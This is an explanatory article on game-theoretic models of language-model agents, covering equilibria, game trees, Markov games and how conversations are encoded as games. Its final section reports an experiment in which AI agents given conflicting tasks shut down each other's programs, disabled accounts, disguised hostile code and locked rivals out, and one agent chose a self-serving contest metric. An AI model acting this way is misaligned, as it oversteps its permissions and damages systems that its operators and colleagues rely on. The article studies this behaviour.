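# Game models of interaction among language-model agents

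## Background: games and language-model agents

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers do. Mathematicians and economists developed it with people, firms and armies in mind. Since about 2023, researchers have also applied it to language-model agents, which now negotiate, bid, trade and divide up work among themselves.

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts over several steps, choosing each output based on a prompt, the text so far and any tools it has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary computer code that writes the prompts, calls the tools, tracks the state and runs the loop without a person guiding each step. Most agents act for a person or organisation, called the agent's principal.

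One example is *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long classified-ads market inside the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent for each employee then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the office chat system, and nobody intervened once the market had opened. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the run that employees honored by exchanging the actual goods.

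A seller's agent listed a ten-year-old folding bike at around $75. The buyer's agent, writing like an exasperated cowboy at its principal's request, offered $55. The seller's agent proposed $65, and the buyer's agent accepted. In another run of the same market, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted for the seller, and the same buyer got the bike for $38.

The right price for the bike depends on how the other agent will respond, so the buyer and seller each need some idea of what the other will do. Asking $75 works if the buyer counters with $55 but fails if the buyer stops replying. Offering $55 is reasonable against an agent that tends to split the difference, but far too generous against the Haiku agent that settled for $38. The cowboy also said before any haggling that it could spend up to $100, which a careful human buyer would have kept quiet.

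Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, point out that developers usually train an agent as if all the other agents were part of a fixed environment, which goes wrong once the others react. Their example is a group of language-model crawlers collecting training data from small code-hosting sites. Together, the crawlers sent so much traffic that some of the sites went down, and then none of them could use those sites.

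### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small example of this kind of trouble. Two agents, Row and Column, each hold an item that is worth 1 to their own principal and 2 to the other agent's principal. Without seeing the other's choice, each agent either hands its item over (cooperates) or keeps it (defects). The first number in each cell below is for Row, the second for Column.

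| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents hand over their items, each ends up with something worth 2. If both keep their items, each has something worth 1. If only one hands over its item, that agent ends up with 0 and the other with 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes the same game with two people and two caps. The name comes from an older story about two prisoners and a prosecutor.

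The two agents are the players, and cooperating and defecting are their moves. Each number is a payoff, which measures how good an outcome is for one player. A strategy is a rule that gives a player's move, or the probability of each move, in every situation where the player may have to choose. Here each player chooses once and observes nothing first, so a strategy is just a move or a probability for each move. A table like this one represents a game in normal form, in which all players choose once and at the same time. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes such a game as a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a function for each player that assigns a payoff to every combination of strategies.

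If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most given the other players' strategies. Defection is Row's best response to either choice by Column, and game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. The table is symmetric, so defection also strictly dominates cooperation for Column. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

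Each player only has to know its own payoffs for the argument to work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Row doesn't have to know Column's payoffs or believe that Column is rational. The exact payoffs don't matter either, as long as their order stays the same. Games like this, in which each player gains by not cooperating but all would be better off if all cooperated, are called social dilemmas.

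Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of the game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) says that one set of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first earns the most that player can get against the others' strategies in the second, and defines an equilibrium as a set that counters itself. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

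Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy chooses among moves at random with set probabilities, and the player then cares about its expected payoff, the average over what might happen. Say Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q. Row's expected payoff is

2pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 3(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 2q − p.

So Row's own cooperation lowers its payoff by 1, Column's cooperation raises it by 2, and Row still does best with p = 0. Some other games have no equilibrium unless players can mix. In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to some other move, so no pair of definite moves is an equilibrium, but it is an equilibrium for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium when players can mix. A game may have several equilibria, and a player can do much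 better in one than in another.

People do not necessarily play the equilibrium of a game. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who are usually credited with discovering the prisoner's dilemma, persuaded two colleagues to play a version of it a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not defect every time. Experiments are likewise needed to find out how language-model agents behave in such games.

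### Games with turns

The bike deal went turn by turn, but a table doesn't show the order of moves. The extensive form does, because it represents a game as a tree of successive moves. For the simplest case, in which everyone sees every move, Osborne's *An introduction to game theory* (2004) lists four components: the players, the complete sequences of moves that can end the game, a function that gives the player who moves at each point, and the players' preferences.

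Suppose a bike is worth $30 to the seller and $70 to the buyer. At the root of the game tree, the seller's agent asks for either $60 or $40. Each price leads to a point where the buyer's agent accepts or rejects, so the tree has four endings. A sale at $60 leaves the seller $30 better off and the buyer $10 better off. A sale at $40 leaves the seller $10 better off and the buyer $30 better off. After a rejection, both get $0.

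This game can be solved by backward induction, which Turocy and von Stengel (2003) define in *Game Theory*. One finds the best last move in each case, takes those moves as given, and then does the same for the move before. After an ask of $60, the buyer's agent compares a payoff of 10 with 0 and accepts. After $40, it compares 30 with 0 and accepts. The seller's agent can work this out in advance, so it compares its own payoffs of 30 and 10 and asks for $60.

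Nash equilibrium alone doesn't get you there. Suppose the buyer's strategy is to reject $60 and accept $40. Then the seller does best to ask for $40, the buyer collects 30, and neither gains by changing its strategy alone. That is a perfectly good Nash equilibrium, and it rests on a threat the buyer would regret carrying out, because turning down an actual offer at $60 costs it 10. Subgame perfection rules such cases out. It requires, as the lecture notes *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* have it, "optimal behavior from any point in the game onward". (A buyer's agent whose prompt forbids it to pay more than $50 is a different matter. If it follows the prompt it really will reject, and the tree above is the wrong tree.)

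Backward induction always finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium in a finite tree of this kind. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham note in *Backward Induction* that the time it takes grows in proportion to the size of the tree. A tree with four endings can be solved almost instantly, but one with a branch for every message an agent might write is too large to solve this way, which causes much of the difficulty in modelling these agents.

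A game tree can also represent chance events and what a player doesn't know. Suppose the buyer values the bike at $70 with probability r and at $50 otherwise, and the seller's agent doesn't know which. The tree now starts with a chance move that picks the value. Each outcome leads to a point where the seller's agent has to name a price. The agent can't tell these two points apart, so they form a single information set. A strategy must give the same move, or the same probabilities over moves, at every point in an information set.

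A buyer who values the bike at $50 accepts $40 and rejects $60. Once the players' strategies are fixed, the probability of any complete play consistent with them is the product of the chance probabilities along it (Etessami, 2016). Asking for $60 therefore earns the seller 30r on average, while asking for $40 earns a certain 10. The best price now depends on the seller's belief about the buyer. The seller should ask for $60 if r is above one third and $40 if it is below.

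Information sets can also represent simultaneous choice. The prisoner's dilemma can be drawn as a tree in which Row moves first and Column's two decision points belong to one information set. Column moves second in the tree but does not know what Row chose.

### Markov games

When an interaction runs too long for a game tree to be practical, or has no fixed end, researchers often model it as a Markov game (the older name is stochastic game). In the version that Lloyd Shapley introduced, the game is in one of a finite number of states at each stage, and every player chooses an action (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2015). The state and the actions determine each player's payoff and the probabilities of the next state.

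Piche and colleagues, who use Markov games to train language-model agents, add a probability distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ, a number below 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, and each agent tries to maximise its expected total discounted reward. When the prisoner's dilemma above is repeated forever with γ = 0.9, two players who always cooperate each get 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20, while two who always defect each get 10.

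In the plain version, every player sees the state. Language-model agents seldom do, so they are better modeled by games with partial observation, in which each player acts on only a signal about the state. In Trust-and-Split, for example, a game that Piche and colleagues designed, each agent gets a private rock-paper-scissors hand that sets how much it values a pile of coins. The agents send one message each and then propose how to split the coins, and neither sees the other's hand until the round is over. *IB-RL* (2026) models a whole two-party dialogue this way, where the conversation so far is public and, in a negotiation, each agent's own valuation is private.

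### What people use the models for

Research in this area has grown quickly and is not well organized. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Sun, Wu and colleagues, sorts it into games as tests of models, game theory as a source of training methods, and game models of how language models affect markets and society. Its chart lists six benchmarks for the tests alone, and one of these, TMGBench, covers 144 two-by-two games. Many of the test results concern models of the GPT-4 era, which often failed to pick the best move in such games. Those models are several generations old, so the results are poor evidence about the agents of late 2026. The tests also present a game as a table in a prompt, which is far simpler than the situation of an agent that has a hundred dollars and must find a bike.

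Hao and colleagues (January 2026) instead organise the work by players, strategies, payoffs and information, and call the research "fragmented". A few months later, *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) calls the results on strategic behaviour "somewhat scattershot". In some studies agents push prices above the competitive level, and in others their choices look close to random.

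People use game models of language-model agents to describe an interaction, to measure the agents in it and to steer them. A description specifies who moves when, what each player knows and what each stands to gain. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) describes haggling over a product in this way. Both agents see the retail price, but only the seller's agent sees the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent knows the budget. The haggling ends when the buyer accepts or rejects, or when the agents reach the round limit.

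Whether agents speak all at once or in turn can greatly affect how well they play. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports experiments by Huang and Xiao with Mafia, a party game in which a group tries to identify hidden adversaries among its members. Groups whose agents all broadcast their statements at once identified the adversaries better than silent groups did, in all nine line-ups of 8 to 46 players. Making the agents speak in turn removed most of that advantage.

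Researchers measure agents by comparing their behavior with a standard taken from the game. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies firms that delegate their bargaining to agents. It uses an equilibrium of the bargaining game as the standard for when the agents reach a deal, what form the contract takes and how the two sides divide the gains. It also varies the model, its provider and the prompt to find out which of a firm's choices affects the outcome.

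There are several ways to steer agents. A designer can move the arithmetic out of the language model, as in Sun and colleagues' bargaining system OG-Narrator, where a separate module generates the offers and the model supplies only the words. Developers can train agents on the game itself, as Piche and colleagues do. Someone can also change the rules. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting always gains a player exactly 1, so fining each defector more than 1 makes cooperation the dominant move, provided that someone can identify defectors and collect the fine.

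## How a conversation is written down as a game

The bike seller in the tree above could choose between only two prices, but a real seller's agent can write anything, so anyone drawing a game tree of a conversation first has to decide what counts as a move. Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues (2024) first described a general way to do this in *States as Strings as Strategies*. They match each part of a dialogue between language models to a part of an extensive-form game, and they stress that many other matchings are possible.

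### A dialogue as a game tree

In one example game, two players, Bob and Suzy, trade fruit. Each starts with a private basket of fruit and a private value for each kind. Bob has an apple and two bananas. He values an apple at 10, a banana at 5, a kiwi at 3 and a blueberry at 1. The players propose trades by email, and each player's payoff is the change in the value of their basket. If Bob swaps a banana for two kiwis, he gains 1.

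The players are Bob and Suzy. Gemp and colleagues treat the language model that writes their emails as part of the rules rather than as a player. It turns a player's choice into text, much as the rules of chess determine the position after a move. In their experiments, one model, Google's PaLM 2 S, writes for both players.

**Moves.** A move is an instruction to the model. On his turn, Bob picks a recipient and one of four tones: "calm", "assertive", "submissive" or "any", which leaves the tone open. Ordinary code puts the tone into a prompt along with Bob's basket, his values and the emails so far, and the model writes the next email. In a game about scheduling a meeting, the moves can be days of the week. In a debate game, they are Aristotle's three modes of persuasion: logos, ethos and pathos. The list of moves can include anything, even a choice of which model to call, as long as it is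 finite.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different emails. The output is fixed once the prompt and the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, are set. The game therefore has a chance move after every instruction that picks one of a few seeds with equal probability, and the instruction and seed together determine the email.

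A **history** is the sequence of instructions and seeds so far, such as (calm, seed 2, assertive, seed 1). Anyone with the model and the starting prompt can rebuild the whole conversation from its history.

**Information sets.** Both players see every email. Each also knows their own basket, values and past instructions, but not the tone the other player chose. Two histories are in the same information set for Suzy if everything she knows is the same in both. Because players know their own past instructions, the game has perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets what they knew or did earlier. Games without perfect recall can take far more computation to solve, though real agents do forget things.

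The conversation ends when the players reach a limit on messages, or when a model that reads the emails judges that it is over. In a separate call, a model then reads the emails and gives each player a payoff. In the fruit game, this model sometimes wrongly treated a final counter-offer as an accepted deal.

Gemp and colleagues released their code as part of OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and solvers, so an algorithm written for poker can also run on a game played through emails about fruit. Strings define most of the game, so a language model can generate many new games by writing new names, fruit baskets and scenarios. The released code assumes that all players have the same list of moves and the same kind of payoff, which rules out, for example, a buyer who can only accept or reject a seller's offers.

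A tree with only a few seeds can also make the players far better informed than they would be in a real conversation. If every combination of tone and seed leads to a differently worded email, any player who knows the tree can infer Bob's tone from the wording, and each of Suzy's information sets shrinks to a single point. The wording also reveals Bob's basket, since the basket is in the prompt too. A tone stays hidden only if another tone can lead to the same text. Players in a real conversation can't match the wording to a tone this way, because there are far too many possible replies to rerun them all.

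### How big the tree gets

With four tones and three seeds, each email can come out in 4 × 3 = 12 ways. A conversation of six emails, three from each side, can therefore go in

12⁶ = 2,985,984

different ways. That is the number of complete conversations, and each one needs a payoff for each player.

The tree has 1 + 12 + 12² + … + 12⁵ = 271,453 points at which somebody chooses a tone. Each leads to 12 possible emails, so a model has to write 3,257,436 emails to fill in the tree and then score 2,985,984 conversations. If the calls are made one at a time and each takes a second, this takes about 72 days. In chess, by contrast, working out the position after a move takes almost no time.

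Small changes to the game greatly change the number of possible conversations. Adding a seventh email raises it to almost 36 million, while stopping at four lowers it to 20,736. Adding a fifth tone to the six-email game raises it to 15⁶, or about 11.4 million. If a chance move at the start deals each player one of three baskets, the original number grows ninefold.

Some solvers sample parts of a tree instead of walking through all of it, but every email they reach still requires a call to a model. The simplest way to reduce the number of calls is to use fewer seeds, but this makes it easier to miss rare outcomes. If the model writes a disastrous email one time in twenty, three random draws will all miss it with probability 0.95³, or about 86 percent. The solver would then recommend a tone without accounting for that risk.

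### Token, message, instruction or program

Gemp and colleagues chose instructions as moves, but a move can be much smaller or much larger than that.

The smallest unit that could count as a move is a token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. Training has traditionally treated each token as an action, as explained in *SPIRAL* (2025), which presents a method for training models on two-player games. This matches how the model works, and the model supplies a probability for each token. But token moves fit conversations badly. *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out that the state grows one token at a time while the model is writing, then jumps by a whole block when a tool or another speaker answers. *Stratagem* (2026) adds that a reward at the end of a game has to be divided among thousands of tokens, most of which mean little by themselves.

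When one player makes several moves in a row and learns nothing in between, a modeler can merge them into one larger move without changing the game's Nash equilibria. The tokens of a single message meet this condition. In a text adventure, for example, the word "go" has no effect until "south" follows it, because such environments execute a command only once it is complete (*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

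This makes the whole message the move, so an agent can do anything it can put into words, and each turn of the conversation is a turn of the game. *MARSHAL* (2025), another training method, connects tokens to messages by computing the probability of a message as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a message has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the model sends it with probability 0.36.

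If each message is a move, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible moves of 100 tokens, most of them gibberish. A training method can handle this because it only needs to sample messages and make the successful ones more likely. An equilibrium solver can't list all the moves, so it can't check that no other message would do better. Gemp and colleagues also object that a solver working at this level would have to find the best string at every point in the game, and would make no use of the model's ability to write.

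That is why they prefer instructions. They also considered letting players choose the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but a game with such continuous choices may have no equilibrium, and nobody can read a strategy from a list of weights. A list of four tones is short and readable. Meta's 2022 system for playing the board game Diplomacy had already done something similar by conditioning its messages on a chosen "intent".

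An instruction is only a useful move if it changes what the model writes. Gemp and colleagues tested this in the debate game. They gave the model a message and asked which mode of persuasion the message used. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The model was right 59 percent of the time, and 75 percent when the prompt included definitions of the three modes. With the definitions, it correctly identified 98 percent of logos messages, but only 56 percent of ethos messages and 61 percent of pathos messages.

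Gemp and colleagues do not count confusions of this kind as a failure, because people can't always read each other's intentions either, and games with imperfect information allow for it. That is fair, but two branches with different labels and nearly the same text give a player little choice. An equilibrium also accounts only for the tones on the list. Bob may have no reason to switch from "calm" to "assertive" and still do much better by mentioning that another buyer wants the bananas. They can extend the list by having a model propose new instructions and keeping those that raise a player's payoff, which helps but still leaves the list finite. In the meeting game, this method added "angry", "happy" and "sad".

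A move can also be a program that plays the whole game. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models submit programs instead of actions, and each program can read the other's code. The players choose their programs simultaneously and only once, however many rounds follow, so the game is in normal form with programs as the moves. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) defines such a program as a function that takes the opponent's source code and returns probabilities over actions. A program for the prisoner's dilemma might cooperate if the other program is equivalent to itself and defect otherwise, which a single choice of "cooperate" or "defect" cannot express.

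Programs also take little compute to run. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) compares agents that call a language model on each of a game's 1,000 turns with a method in which the model writes a complete strategy as code and improves it over 20 rounds. The number of calls in the second method depends on the number of improvement rounds, not on the length of the game. The code sometimes doesn't run, and the model has to write it again.

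*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. Analysing that code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. The paper's own game replaces code with plain-prose documents that a language model interprets. Prose can cover situations that programmers would not want to spell out in code, but two readings of the same document may differ, so the strategy is no longer exact.

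| One move is | What the model gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| a token | an exact match with how the text comes about, and a known probability for each move | other players can't react in mid-message, and the reward is far from most moves |
| a message | the natural turns of a conversation, with everything an agent could write | far too many moves for a solver to list |
| an instruction | a short, readable list that existing solvers can handle | every approach that isn't on the list |
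| a program | a whole strategy in one move, which others can read beforehand | code may fail to run, and open-ended talk is hard to program |

Messages are usually best for training an agent, and most recent training methods use them. Instructions make more sense for computing an equilibrium. Programs suit principals who are willing to commit to a strategy in advance and let the other side inspect it.

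### Putting the model back into the player

Treating the language model as part of the game's rules works when one person sets up the whole conversation, but less well when two firms bring their own agents, because changing one firm's model would then change the game. Later formalisms define the game separately from the agents.

Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, write a conversation as a game most explicitly. Their text-mediated stochastic game is a Markov game with partial observation, in which players observe only strings of text. It has the usual parts of a Markov game, plus a rule that produces each player's text from the state. The definition does not include a language model. In Snake, one of their two test games, the actions are up, down, left and right.

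The agent comes in as a separate object, a "language agent policy" with four parts: a language model, the settings that control its random sampling, a prompt template, and a parser that turns text into an action. At each step the agent

1. puts the observation into the template,
2. samples a reply from the model, and
3. runs the parser on the reply.

If the parser finds no valid action, a recovery rule in the game takes over, for instance by doing nothing or acting at random.

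The probability of an action is therefore the total probability of the replies that the parser reads as that action. Suppose the model writes "left" with probability 0.5, "go left" with 0.2 and "west" with 0.1, and the parser accepts only the first two. The agent goes left with probability 0.7, and one time in ten the recovery rule chooses the action because the parser rejects "west", even though its meaning is clear. A better parser would turn the same language model into a different player. A finding that some model "defects in the prisoner's dilemma" thus depends partly on its template, settings and parser.

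This representation works best for games with few possible actions. In a negotiation, the wording of a message affects the other side, and a parser that reduces an email to "offer $55" discards the rest unless the designer counts the full text as part of the action. Dilkes and colleagues define the game for any number of players but train only one. The other snake in their experiments moves at random and counts as part of the environment.

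*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in which 76 teams entered 944 agents. It uses a single definition of a game to cover both open talk and fixed moves. An action is any text a language model can produce. The game specifies which texts are admissible for each player in each state, and any other text is an invalid move with consequences set by the rules. The rest of the definition is that of a Markov game with partial observation, except that a function determines who must act in each state and rewards come only at the end.

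The three-player prisoner's dilemma in the competition shows the benefit. Each round starts with a talking phase, in which any text is admissible. A decision phase follows, in which the agent must write a "cooperate" or "defect" tag for each opponent. In Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide troops among three battlefields, a move is admissible only if it has the right format and its three numbers stay within the troop limit.

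Invalid moves were common. In the final stage, at least one error occurred in 8.5 percent of Colonel Blotto games, 38.6 percent of Codenames games (in which one teammate gives a one-word clue to words on a board), and 50.3 percent of Secret Mafia games (a version of the Mafia game described earlier). The three-player prisoner's dilemma had none, probably because the decision is so simple and because the game replaces an invalid answer with a default move. A textbook game tree has no branch for an illegal clue, but an illegal clue ends a game of Codenames, so a tree without those branches would misdescribe more than a third of the matches.

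The function that specifies who acts can name several players at once, so the modeler doesn't have to represent simultaneous choices as successive ones and use information sets to hide the earlier choices. Software usually generates the messages one at a time, however, so it must keep agents from seeing each other's messages for the current round until all of them have been generated. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how one experiment does this. The code generates the first agent's message and holds it back, generates the second agent's message from the history up to the previous round, and only then shows both. The loop is "sequential in execution but simultaneous in strategic information". If the code added the first message to the shared history immediately, the second agent would be answering it, and the game would no longer have simultaneous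 messages.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and somebody has to decide whether that text is part of the move. He, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Strat-Reasoner*, a method for training models to reason about opponents, say it isn't. They use a Markov game in which two players alternate and the state is the dialogue so far. Each output is a pair (z, a), where z is private reasoning and a is the public action. Only the action joins the state:

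sₜ₊₁ = [sₜ ; aₜ].

So if an agent reasons "my limit is $70, but I'll start at $55" and then writes "Would you take $55?", only the question becomes part of the game. The opponent can't respond to the reasoning. The agent can't retrieve it from the state either, and may have to work out its plan again on the next turn. *Stratagem*, by contrast, counts the full response, including the reasoning, as the action and appends it to the context.

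Splitting the output also exposes a problem that a single move would hide. When an agent does badly, its reasoning may have been wrong, or it may have reasoned well and then written something that didn't follow from it. The reward alone doesn't show which happened, as He and colleagues point out. Unlike the other two definitions, theirs has no rule for what each player observes, so everything in the state except the reasoning is common knowledge. The model would need an addition to represent a buyer's private budget.

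### From a description to a tree

In all of these formalisms, a person writes the game down. Deng, Wang and Savani (2025), in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, use a language model to do this instead. Their system, GameInterpreter, converts an ordinary English description of a game into a complete extensive-form tree, written as Python code for Gambit. Gambit, a widely used package for analysing games, can then compute the Nash equilibria.

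Imperfect information is the hard part to translate because a description rarely lists information sets. Instead, it contains a sentence like "the second firm doesn't know which product the first firm chose", and the translator has to work out which points in the game tree belong to the same information set. Deng and colleagues therefore split the task in two.

In the first stage, the model writes only the commands that group decision points into information sets, giving its reasoning in comments. The prompt includes three worked examples. In a game where player 1 chooses L, C or R, and player 2 can recognise L but can't tell C from R, the model should put player 2's decision points after C and R into one information set and leave the point after L ungrouped. These commands already determine part of the tree, because they have to name the moves that lead to each point.

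In the second stage, the model gets the description again with its first answer and writes the code for the whole tree. If the code crashes, the system sends the error message back and asks for a correction, up to three times. This catches commands that Gambit can't run, but code that puts the wrong points into an information set can run without an error. Deng and colleagues checked every result by hand.

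The test set has 18 descriptions, each of a different game, including rock-paper-scissors, a three-card version of poker called Kuhn poker, a variant of Nim with altered payoffs, and three newly invented games. A model is less likely to have memorised the answers for the altered and invented games. Eleven of the 18 games have imperfect information. The system translated each description five times, and GPT-4o performed best of the three models tested.

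| GPT-4o | Perfect information (7 games) | Imperfect information (11 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the first stage: at least one of five correct | 7 | 2 |
| Without the first stage: all five correct | 5 | 1 |
| Full system: at least one of five correct | 7 | 11 |
| Full system: all five correct | 7 | 4 |

The first stage makes most of the difference. In the games with imperfect information, the number of correct translations rises from 9 out of 55 to 40 out of 55. Getting every game right at least once is of limited use, since a user who doesn't already know the right tree can't tell which of the five answers to trust. For Kuhn poker, only two of the five were correct. The older GPT-4 translated 15 of the 18 games correctly at least once, and GPT-3.5 only one. All three models are old, so these figures are better evidence of the value of splitting the task than of how well a model of late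 2026 would do.

Deng and colleagues also ran the system on 112 descriptions from earlier work by Mensfelt and colleagues, nearly all of them everyday stories built on five classic two-by-two games. The system got 102 right on the first attempt and the other ten on the second.

Kuhn poker was the largest game in either set, with 25 decision points and 30 endings. The six-email fruit game has almost a hundred thousand times as many endings, too many for a model to write out branch by branch. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), from Google DeepMind, avoids writing out the tree by having a language model translate the rules into a small program that lists the legal moves, computes the next state and detects when the game ends. A search algorithm then uses the program to explore only the parts of the tree it needs. For games with hidden information, the model also writes functions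 that estimate the hidden state. The method covered ten games, of which five had imperfect information and four were new.

*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes how that method catches mistakes. The code has to pass unit tests and reproduce recorded games, and the model rewrites it when it fails. With such checks, translation no longer depends on someone reading every tree. By September 2026, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) had reported 360 games translated from Wikipedia's rules into OpenSpiel, including Achi, a board game from Ghana won by the first player to get three counters in a row.

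Wikipedia's article on Achi says what a move is, but a negotiation by email has no such description. Someone has to decide whether a move is a message, a tone or a program before a translator can start. The automatic checks can also miss errors. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) finds that a program that predicts the next state correctly in randomly played games may still not be good enough to play with. Random play seldom reaches the situations in which a rare rule applies, so the program can get that rule wrong and still pass. A player who is trying to win may seek out those situations.

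## Moves the game model leaves out

A game tree is complete only if it includes every move the players can make. The tree for chess is complete because the rules forbid all other moves. An agent with a command line can delete a file, email a stranger or change the password on a machine that the other players need, even if the person who drew the tree didn't think of those moves.

### Three copies, one program

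Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents did a great deal of this. Three copies of one Claude model each had their own virtual machine. A fourth machine ran an application's back end (the part that runs on a server), which was written in Python. One copy had instructions to rewrite the back end in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, none knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 per model.

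All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and they retaliated. They shut down one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and disguised hostile code.

Some episodes ended when one agent cut off the others' access, some when all but one agent gave up, and some in a truce. Others never settled. A truce required every agent to agree on a way to end the conflict, and in many truces the agents apologised, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to step in. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers "have behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

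Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98 percent of the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce. But in some Mythos episodes that Anthropic counts as truces, one agent locked the others out before reversing the lockout and making a truce. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner.

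The blog post *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the 98 percent does not estimate how often real conflicts end well. The researchers assigned the contradictory tasks themselves and gave the agents administrator rights, a combination that the post says is probably rare in normal use. Anthropic says that behavior in a real deployment inspired the design, but gives no details. The experiment is much better evidence of what agents may do once they are in such a conflict.

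### Insist or yield

Suppose an analyst had modelled this conflict beforehand. A natural choice is a game in normal form, in which each agent either insists on its own language or yields. An agent that insists alone gets its version running, which is worth 3. If two or more insist, they keep overwriting each other and each loses 1. Yielding is worth 0. These are the payoffs for any one of the three agents:

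| | Neither of the others insists | At least one other insists |
|---|---|---|
| This agent insists | 3 | −1 |
| This agent yields | 0 | 0 |

There is a Nash equilibrium in which only the Rust agent insists, and one each for Go and TypeScript. The agents have no obvious way to choose among the three. There is also an equilibrium in which all of them use the same mixed strategy. If each insists with probability p, insisting earns an agent

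3(1 − p)² − [1 − (1 − p)²] = 4(1 − p)² − 1

on average. This equals the 0 from yielding when p is one half. Two or more agents then insist half the time, exactly one insists three-eighths of the time, and each agent expects a payoff of 0.

This is a reasonable first model, and it predicts that some episodes will get stuck. But it puts force and passivity in the same cell, because in both cases one agent's version survives and the other two agents stop. It doesn't distinguish agents who lost access to the machine from agents who chose to stop.

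Adding a move for **disabling a rival** changes the game's equilibria. Suppose an agent that locks out the others gets its version running but loses d from its payoff, where d covers everything it dislikes about doing so. An agent that was going to yield can now get 3 − d instead of 0, so if d is less than 3, none of the three equilibria with a single insister survives. Speed also matters, because an agent that loses its access first can't retaliate, and a table of simultaneous choices can't show who acts first. An agent running on Mythos Preview weighed roughly this trade-off. It called revoking the others' access "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", and set that against an endless conflict that would leave the system unusable.

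**Appealing to a human** adds a player to the game. In the payoff table, an agent that stops work and asks for help looks the same as one that yields, so a rival that carries on appears to receive a payoff of 3. But the person might reverse the rival's work, choose another language or never read the message. The analyst can't assign payoffs to the appeal without estimating what the person will do.

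### A contest written during play

In several episodes, agents running on Mythos 5 proposed comparing how well the application performed in each language, with the losers giving way. In the case Anthropic describes in most detail, Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents handed over the codebase and abandoned their instructions.

Given the payoffs above, they might agree to this because each expects to do better. In a fair contest, each agent wins one time in three and expects a payoff of 1, compared with 0 in the mixed equilibrium. A lopsided contest can also be acceptable. If Rust wins eight times in ten and the others once each, the expected payoffs are 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3, all still above 0. Once the winner insists, the losers do best to yield, because they would lose 1 by insisting.

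That last step fails if a loser can disable the winner for less than 3. The losing agents in the experiment still gave way. They may have attached a large penalty to using force, or some value to keeping an agreement, but an analyst can't tell which from the outcome alone.

The contest was also less neutral than it looked. The Rust agent reasoned that an "objective, verifiable criterion" would probably favor Rust, and called its own proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". One reasoning trace also included a warning against being seen to shop for metrics. The important strategic choice was therefore what to measure, which the agents decided before any program ran. A game model that covered only the performance tests would omit this choice, even though it was the part of the game that the Rust agent was trying hardest to win.

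One can object that the agents never wrote a new game. A proposal is a message, messages can be moves, and a large enough tree already contains every contest that the agents might describe. This is formally correct, but nobody can list the branches of that tree. The agents could have proposed to compare speed, memory use or the number of bugs, or to flip a coin. Once they agreed on one contest, they had a small game that an analyst could write down, and its rules came from the players. (A designer can also impose a contract from outside, but then somebody other than the players chooses the terms.)

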